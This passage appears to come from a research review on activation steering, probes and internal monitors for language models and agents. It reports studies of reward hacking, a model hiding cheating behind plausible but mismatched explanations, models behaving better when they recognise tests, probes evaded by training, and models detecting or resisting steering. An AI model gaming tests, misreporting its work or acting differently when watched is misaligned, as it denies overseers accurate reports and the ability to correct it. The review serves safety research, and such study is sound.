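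Transfer results also need a comparison with the unsteered model. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* describes a study by Agarwal in which vectors carried over from another model won 71.0% of comparisons over 20 ordered pairs. The unsteered baseline was 65.7% and the target model's own vectors reached only 68.0%, so there was little effect to carry over.

Murphy and Brostow scrambled the word pairs used to fit their maps, and the correlation between side effects disappeared. They also replaced the trained layers of ten models with random ones while keeping each model's trained output vocabulary. Similarity between the models' geometries fell only from 0.78 to 0.57, on a scale where unrelated geometries score 0. Much of the geometric agreement therefore comes from the output vocabulary, and the rest comes from the trained layers.

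All of these steering tests transfer single directions between models. Armstrong and colleagues note that they did not test sparse features or circuits, and none of the studies transfers a curved manifold from one language model to another. The neuron studies compare models that differ only in their seed, but the steering studies compare models that differ in several ways at once, so they can't show how much of a loss comes from the seed alone.

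### After a model is updated

A finetuned model starts from the original's weights, so its coordinates probably keep much of their meaning, and engineers can try an old vector without a map between the two models. Finetuning can still rotate the direction that controls a behavior. If the direction rotates by 30 degrees, the old vector keeps 87% of its effect (the cosine of the angle), but its perpendicular component, which is half as long as the vector, may cause side effects. At 60 degrees, half of the effect remains and the perpendicular component is 87% as long as the vector.

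The right strength can change even if the direction does not. In the earlier example, which used Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a strength of 2 gave the behavior a 50% probability. If an update made the unsteered model less likely to show the behavior (b = −6 instead of −4), the same vector at the same strength would give only a 12% probability.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) provides direct evidence of such losses. It trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between base models and their instruction-tuned or math-tuned versions. In three groups of models, base models gained 28 to 74% as much from a related model's vectors as from their own. Most swaps gave some improvement, so a vector from a related model is a reasonable starting point, but it can lose more than half its effect.

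A control handle can also carry over between finetuned versions of the same model. Syed describes work by Soligo and colleagues in which a direction from one finetuned version of a Qwen2.5 model removed misaligned behavior from versions finetuned in other ways. However, those versions had all learned the same kind of misbehavior, and an ordinary update may change many behaviors at once.

Monitoring can also fail after an update. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when finetuning penalizes whatever a fixed probe detects, the probe's score can fall while the behavior persists. Such training is more likely to cause this failure than an ordinary update because it favors changes that escape the probe. The paper's remedy is to refit the probe on the same labeled texts while the model changes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026)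 measures how far fixed probes' readings drift over several stages of finetuning. Developers could also run this check on a deployed model.

Even if a probe still works on another model, steering may not, because the best directions for the two often differ. None of these studies tests a safety-related steering vector across successive updates of a deployed model while measuring its side effects and the share of inputs it moves the wrong way. Until such evidence exists, engineers should keep the original labeled examples, rebuild the vector after each update, and test the old and new vectors on the same inputs.

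## What overseers of agents need from steering

Engineers usually test a steering vector on single answers, but an agent may read files, call tools and act on the results over hundreds of steps, with the vector active throughout. A success rate that is high enough for one answer can therefore be too low for a whole task.

### Reliability over a whole task

Suppose steering keeps an agent's behavior acceptable 95% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent. The chance of getting through 20 steps without a failure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To keep 95% of 20-step runs free of failures, steering would have to work 99.74% of the time at each step, or fail about once in 390 steps. At that rate, about 40% of 200-step runs would still have at least one failure.

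Steps in the same task are rarely independent, because they share instructions, tools and subject matter. In each row of the table, steering works 95% of the time on average, so a 20-step run averages one failure.

| Pattern of failures | Runs without a failure | Average failures in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is independent | 36% | 1.6 |
| Steering works at every step in half of the runs and at 90% of steps in the other half | 56% | 2.3 |
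| Steering fails at every step in 5% of runs and never in the rest | 95% | 20 |

When steering failures are correlated within a run, more runs have no failures, but the remaining runs have more failures each. That may suit someone whose agent drafts emails for review, because a run that fails at every step is easy to spot. It is much worse if the agent can delete files. Steering failures probably are correlated, since whether a vector moves the model the wrong way depends heavily on the input. A test with 1,000 steps from 50 runs may therefore provide little more evidence than a test with 50 independent steps.

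One failure can also cause others, because the agent reads its own earlier output. If the success rate drops from 95% to 50% after the first failure, the average number of failures per run rises from one to about four. The share of runs with no failures stays at 36%, so a test that measured only that share would not detect the difference.

Catching failures early helps a lot. If a monitor catches four out of five failures, and the agent then repeats those steps successfully, the share of steps left with a failure falls from 5% to 1%, and 82% of 20-step runs finish with no uncaught failures.

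How reliable an intervention must be depends on what it is used for. Operators who correct an agent's behavior in deployment need the most reliability, because every error affects a real task. Researchers also alter a model's internal state during testing to see how it would behave under other conditions. An error in testing can produce a misleading result, but it doesn't affect users. Monitoring only reads the agent's internal activity, so it can't disturb the agent, but it changes nothing until a person or another system responds.

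### Steering an agent's actions

An early example of steering an agent involved single neurons. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that earlier researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

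Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, each a grid of neurons laid out like the maze, whose activity tracked the location of the cheese. Raising the activation of one neuron in one of these channels could draw the agent toward the matching square, though this worked less well for squares far from the agent's usual route to the corner. They also computed a direction, the network's activations in a maze with cheese minus those in the same maze without it. Subtracting this direction from the activations made the agent largely ignore the cheese, while adding it had little effect.

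Changing one neuron could steer the agent because the neuron's place in the grid gave it a clear meaning and later layers already turned locations into routes. Control was incomplete, partly because other channels still carried the original location. Language models that use tools have no such map of their goals, and researchers mostly steer them along directions in activation space.

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes experiments in which Wu and colleagues added the average difference between a model's states for two tools. This switched the model's choice from one tool to the other with high accuracy. The model then wrote arguments in the format the new tool required, so steering one decision can be enough to change the rest of the call to match. But these tests covered a single choice from a menu, and related methods handle only a choice between two options, such as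 whether to use a tool. An agent may have dozens of tools and also has to decide when to stop.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B along the same direction that a probe uses to detect whether the model is about to call a tool. Steering one way induced calls that the model had wrongly left out, and steering the other way suppressed unnecessary ones.

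However, the experiment steered only cases in which the model had made a mistake, and the researchers knew which way to push. An operator usually doesn't know whether a decision is wrong or which way to push it. If an agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 decisions, a push that reverses 80% of the mistakes corrects 16. If the same push also reverses 15% of the 80 correct decisions, it adds 12 mistakes. The total falls only from 20 to 16, although a test on the mistakes alone would show an 80% success rate.

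A constant push is especially unsuitable when the right action changes during a task. *RealControlBench* (2026) tests this with 600 conversations, divided equally among situations where the agent should call a tool, ask for missing information, or do nothing because no suitable tool is available. In the last group, the missing tool becomes available a few messages later and the agent should then use it, so a vector that makes the agent hold back would be right at first and then wrong. The benchmark builds its vectors from pairs of examples with the same request and list of tools, then applies them to both single decisions and whole conversations to show whether a vector that works once keeps working as the situation changes.

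One remedy is to steer only when a separate detector signals a need for it, as Siu and colleagues did in one of their safeguards. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) applies this idea to teams of agents with different roles, where one agent may start doing another's job. With this approach, the detector's mistakes become part of the error rate.

Bonás and colleagues' study of unsafe tool calls is still among the better evidence that steering can change consequential actions without much harm to ordinary tool use. But even the 35-percentage-point reduction in the larger Llama is far from the 99.74% success rate in the 20-step example.

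Operators can also steer an agent with text. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supervising model reads a search agent's question and all its actions so far. When it intervenes, it writes a note of one to three sentences, such as the exact search to run next. The agent sees the note for one action only. People can read and log these notes, and unlike a fixed vector, a note can respond to what has just happened in the task. But the supervisor sees only what the agent sees, so it has no information about internal activity that never reaches the text. The most informative comparison would use the same trigger for notes and vectors and measure completed tasks, but none of these tool-use experiments does this.

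### Character traits in long conversations

Operators can steer a trait that affects many actions instead of steering each action separately. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built directions for traits such as "evil", flattery and making up facts in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave a language model a short description of each trait, and it wrote instructions to show or avoid the trait and questions likely to bring it out. The vector was the difference between the mean activations for answers that showed the trait and for answers that avoided it.

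The vectors were used for monitoring as well as correction. Projecting the model's state just before an answer onto the vector predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.83. Most of this correlation came from large differences between instructions, so the projections are less useful for detecting small changes under the same instruction.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that correction worked better during finetuning than after it. When finetuning had already given a model an unwanted trait, subtracting the trait's vector while the model ran weakened the trait, but strong steering also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during finetuning and removing it before deployment limited the unwanted change with less damage to the model's abilities. The vector already supplies the trait during training, so the weights need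 to change less to produce it. An agent trained this way also needs no steering at each step, so steering errors can't accumulate as it runs.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for a single direction that measures how close a model is to its usual assistant persona. They recorded Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in 275 roles, and found that the main direction of variation separated assistant-like roles from others. In long simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code, but drifted away in emotional conversations that resembled therapy and in discussions about the nature of AI.

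Lu and colleagues corrected this drift by setting a minimum:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − v·h) v

Here h is the state, v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest allowed position along v. If τ is 2, a state at 3 stays where it is, while a state at 0.5 moves up by 1.5. With τ set within the normal range, this roughly halved harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to elicit them, with little effect on tests of ability.

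This kind of edit suits long tasks better than a constant push because it leaves most normal states unchanged and grows only with the drift. It resembles the limits that Vogels and colleagues place on steering strength, although it restricts only one direction. But roughly half of the harmful answers remained, and an agent can also do damage while behaving exactly like a helpful assistant, so an operator would still need monitors for specific kinds of misbehavior.

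### Monitors in production

Many internal monitors start with a probe. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a version that uses more compute than usual, in which the model first reads a description of what the monitor should look for and the probe then reads the resulting activations.

Probes need little computation, so developers can use them to screen far more activity than people could read. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* adds that the probes read the model's activity at every token it generates and pass on anything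 concerning.

Misbehavior is rare, so a probe can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. If a million agent steps contain ten serious incidents, a probe that catches 90% of the incidents and wrongly flags 1% of normal steps would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which nine are real. If a second monitor dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, people have to check about 108 cases, eight of them real. The second stage makes the workload manageable, but it can't recover the incident the probe missed.

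Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also built systems that begin with probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*. Anthropic's probes read all layers and judge a request together with its answer, while Google DeepMind's read one middle layer and judge only the request. Both systems look for misuse by people, such as attempts to get help with weapons or hacking, so they provide little evidence about how well probes detect misbehavior that starts with the model.

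Other probes look for the model's own misbehavior, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. The company, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect this signal in real time.

Overseers can miss such behavior when they read an agent's output. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first took some reports of cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for errors by the automatic grader, because the model's explanations looked honest. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the explanations gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, which hid what the model's solution did.

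Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a more general reason for monitoring internal activity. More capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

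Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, but according to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of the update, they can catch problems that output monitors miss.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator, which uses two copies of a language model. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. No one has to label the activations or decide in advance which concepts to look for.

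This training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can reconstruct the activation, and does not directly reward them for being true. A description with a false detail can still lead to a close reconstruction if the rest of it is informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods. But an operator can't tell from a single alarming sentence alone whether it is true.

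An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the translations helped researchers find the training data responsible. In a case like this, developers can fix the cause in training instead of steering against the symptom at every step.

OpenAI also treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection. The GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says that the model's underlying alignment is the main way to avoid harm and that nothing can replace it.

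### Testing a model that recognizes the test

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave in use, but the prediction fails if the model behaves better because it recognizes the test. peralice gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line lowered the cheating rate from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The result comes from one unusual environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

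Models can also recognize tests without saying so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, written translations of Claude's activity indicated a belief that it was being tested. They did so for less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. These figures depend on the accuracy of the translations, but the large gap suggests that models can often tell benchmarks from normal use.

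How often a model recognizes tests is not a measure of how much this changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model found that an internal sense of being tested had affected a concrete choice in 43% of test transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

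The misbehavior rate developers measure depends on how often a model recognizes tests and how much its behavior changes when it does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes for real and 2% of those it takes for tests. If it recognizes 43% of the tests, developers will measure a rate of 6.6%, but the rate in real use would be about 10%. If the model misbehaved equally often in both kinds of situation, recognizing tests would not affect the measured rate.

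Overseers can use steering to estimate this difference. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations related to tests and artificial scenarios, then repeated some of its safety tests. Some of these edits made misbehavior more common, which suggested that the model had behaved well partly because it recognized the tests. Anthropic still judged the model better aligned than its predecessors. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind opened the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with this work, as an influential example of interpretability helping with a current safety problem.

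Misbehavior may also rise after steering because the edit damaged the model or changed something besides its belief about being tested. Researchers can check this by repeating the test with other directions that change the model's text about as much, and by confirming that the steered model still understands the task. If misbehavior rises only when the edit reduces signs of test awareness, that is better evidence that the model had been behaving well because it believed it was being tested.

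Hua, Qin and colleagues, in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), tested steering on a model whose behavior in normal use they already knew. They had trained this 49-billion-parameter model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) when it detected signs of a test, but not in normal use. They built a steering vector from the model as it was before this training. Steering with that vector made the trained model write code as it did in normal use, even when the prompt clearly indicated a test.

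This is stronger evidence than a change in misbehavior alone, because the researchers could compare the steered model with its known behavior outside tests. At least in this case, the vector also worked on a behavior the model learned after engineers built the vector. But type hints are a simple habit that the researchers deliberately trained, and a model's reasons for behaving well in a safety test may be harder to separate from its sense that it is being tested.

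Developers can also make the tests more realistic. The Anthropic *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri 2.0, a tool for automated tests of model behavior, as having better safeguards against unrealistic scenarios. Realistic scenarios avoid the side effects of steering, but they become harder to produce as models get better at spotting small inconsistencies. If a more realistic version of a test and a steered version raise misbehavior by similar amounts, damage from steering is less likely to explain the result.

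### Detecting and resisting steering

A model steered to believe that a test is real might notice the edit. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added directions for particular concepts to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it almost never reported an injection when there was none. So it could detect injected concepts, but unreliably, and it knew from the question what to look for.

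Training makes models much better at detecting steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa finetuned seven open models to report when they were being steered. When injected with concepts left out of its training, the best model detected 95.5% of the injections and named 71.2% of the concepts. This ability did not transfer to vectors from methods that produced very different directions. Most importantly, detection did not help the models resist steering, which influenced the finetuned models more than the originals in realistic settings.

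Models can also counteract steering without being asked to detect it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie and colleagues used sparse features to push models toward irrelevant topics. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped partway through an answer, started again and gave a better one while the steering was still active. Smaller models did this less often. Disabling 26 features linked to this recovery reduced new attempts by 25%, while telling the model to check itself made new attempts about four times as common.

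An informal experiment in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests that the range of useful steering strengths may shrink as models grow. Gemma 3 models of different sizes were steered with the difference between "owl" and "hawk" and asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). Five simple programming problems were used to measure how much steering damaged the models' abilities. Small models answered "owl" while they could still write code, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two other factual questions, tested only in the three smaller models, showed a similar trend.

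The author suspects that larger models store well-known facts more redundantly, so later layers restore the right answer after the edit. Mice recovered from silencing in a similar way when the untouched hemisphere still held the plan. A commenter suggests that steering in a straight line may push larger models off-manifold more easily, and another recommends steering more layers. The results don't show that larger models detected the edit, and with one simple kind of vector and three questions, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

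Results from Llama 3.3 70B, which McKenzie and colleagues found could recover from steering, also conflict with the idea that large models are generally hard to steer. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) found a direction that distinguished two ways the model responded to prompts. Adding it raised the rate of one response from 0% to 86%, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. Removing it more than halved that response's natural rate.

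The difference may come from what the researchers steered the model toward. Jalal-Kamali steered toward a response that the model already gives to some prompts, whereas McKenzie and colleagues steered toward irrelevant topics, and the Gemma experiment steered toward a false fact. An irrelevant answer conflicts with the question, but a choice between two reasonable responses conflicts with nothing in the prompt. Suppressing test awareness falls somewhere in between, because the model has to accept something false, but the evidence against it may be weak.

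Resistance to steering matters more for agents than for models that give short answers, because an agent that steering has pushed off course can read what it wrote and has many more steps in which to correct itself. This correction is welcome if the steering was a mistake, but it undermines steering that an operator relies on. Tests of the next token or the first paragraph can't detect such a recovery, so operators have to compare steered and unsteered agents at the end of tasks and count how many runs returned to the original behavior along the way.
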